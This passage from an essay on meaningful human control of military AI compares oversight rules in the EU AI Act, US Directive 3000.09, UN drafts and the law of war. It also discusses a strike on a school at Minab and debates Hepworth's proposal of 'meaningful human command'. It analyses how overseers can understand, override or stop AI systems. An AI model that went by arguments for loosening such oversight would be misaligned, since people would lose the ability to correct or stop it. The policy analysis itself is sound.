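| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Overseers can understand the system, interpret its output and stay alert to automation bias | Overseers can override or stop it, and have the authority to do so |
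| US Directive 3000.09 | Trained operators can readily understand the interface and see the system's status | Operators have clear procedures for switching functions off, and the weapon stops or asks for input if it cannot stay within the commander's limits |
| UN group's drafts of 2025 | Users receive training | Users limit the weapon's targets, duration and area |
| Customary law of war | Attackers verify the target | Attackers cancel or suspend the attack if the target proves not to be military |

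All four sets of rules combine the two kinds of duty, so their drafters evidently did not think informing people was enough. But a stop button satisfies the design duty in Article 14 even if the overseer's employer punishes anyone who presses it. Article 26 helps prevent this by requiring that the overseer have authority. None of the rules in the table sets a minimum time for a decision.

Of these rules, only the law of war clearly governed the decisions about Minab. The AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, and the American directive covers weapons, not the databases and chatbots that inform the people who aim them. The UN mission applied the law of war when it concluded that the American failure to update the school's record and confirm the target "went beyond mere negligence", as The Times of Israel reports. The mission is not a court, and its finding is not legally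 binding.

### The case for putting information first

Defenders of the information-processing view can argue that without information, the other conditions don't give an operator meaningful control. Suppose that 10 targets on a list of 1,000 are mistakes, and an officer has the authority to veto any 50. An officer who knows nothing about the targets can only choose at random, and will on average cancel 0.5 mistaken strikes and 49.5 legitimate ones. Most people wouldn't call that meaningful control, although the officer has a free choice, real authority and a veto that works.

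The rival accounts also depend on information, since tracing requires a person who understands the system and tracking requires a system that responds to the facts. Calvert reports a consensus in the debate on autonomous weapons that the most basic requirements include accurate information about the outcome sought, the technology and the context of use. They also include the possibility of timely intervention and some standard of accountability, so the consensus supports the claim that information is necessary, but not that it is sufficient.

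Minab is the hardest case for the defenders, but they have a good reply. If much of the target list was ten years old, a warning that a record was old did little to distinguish the school from hundreds of other sites. The high-priority colour at Milford Haven had the same problem, because it marked nearly nine alarms in ten. If the 2019 note had appeared beside the school's entry, commanders would probably have removed the school from the list. On this account, commanders lacked the right information despite the warning, and the remedy is to connect the two databases. Palantir has since developed tools that recheck the intelligence behind a target, which is consistent with this reasoning.

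Connecting the databases would be worthwhile, but replying this way changes the standard after the event, which makes the claim that information is enough impossible to test. The Pentagon's platform had already specified what commanders ought to know, which was that certain records needed verification before anyone relied on them. By that standard, the commanders were informed in time. They still had to choose how much risk to civilians to accept for the sake of speed, and they could have chosen differently with the same information.

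### Command instead of control

Hepworth and colleagues think the debate is about the wrong goal. They want to replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human command", modelled on mission command, which goes back to the Prussian army and which most Western armies profess to follow. Under mission command, a commander sets out the purpose of an operation, the desired result, the limits and the acceptable risk. Subordinates then decide how to achieve the result, without the commander supervising each step.

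A commander might order a group of drones to find missile launchers in a valley, stay at least 500 metres from any village and return if they lose contact for 20 minutes. The drones would choose their own routes and methods within those limits. The philosopher Kate Devitt, who introduced the phrase "meaningful human command" in 2023, proposed more specific directives that would set out in advance what a system may do in various situations, much like the instructions patients leave for their future medical care.

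Hepworth and colleagues give several reasons for the change. An enemy can jam the link an operator would use to intervene. If a person has to follow each step, the machine loses the speed that made it worth having. They also find it paradoxical to buy autonomous systems and then restrict them so that people can control them. Command could satisfy the tracking condition better than supervision, since the machine would act on the commander's reasons even when nobody could reach it.

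However, their own assessment of whether each principle of mission command can apply to machines reveals a difficulty. They judge that risk acceptance and competence can apply, but answer "yes and no" for shared understanding, the commander's intent, orders and disciplined initiative, and "no" for mutual trust. The principles that don't fully apply are most of what allows a commander to let a human subordinate act without supervision. A lieutenant who is ordered to attack a convoy but finds a wedding party can see that the order no longer makes sense, and can face a court martial for carrying it out anyway.

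Hepworth and colleagues also reject the worry that autonomous weapons leave nobody responsible, arguing that a chain of human decisions always leads to their use. The chain behind the Minab strike was complete, from the analysts to the commanders, but that alone does not identify anyone who both understood what the building was and could have spared it. Tracing in the full sense requires someone in the chain to have understood enough.

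The disagreement is partly about definitions. Hepworth and colleagues define meaningful human control as direct oversight of a system's actions. Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven do not require anyone to supervise the machine, and van Diggelen and colleagues count limits set in advance as control. Under any of these definitions, a commander must be able to predict how a machine will interpret an order in situations the order does not cover. Commanders can learn this only from tests in conditions like those they expect to face, and they need the results before they decide whether to use the machine.
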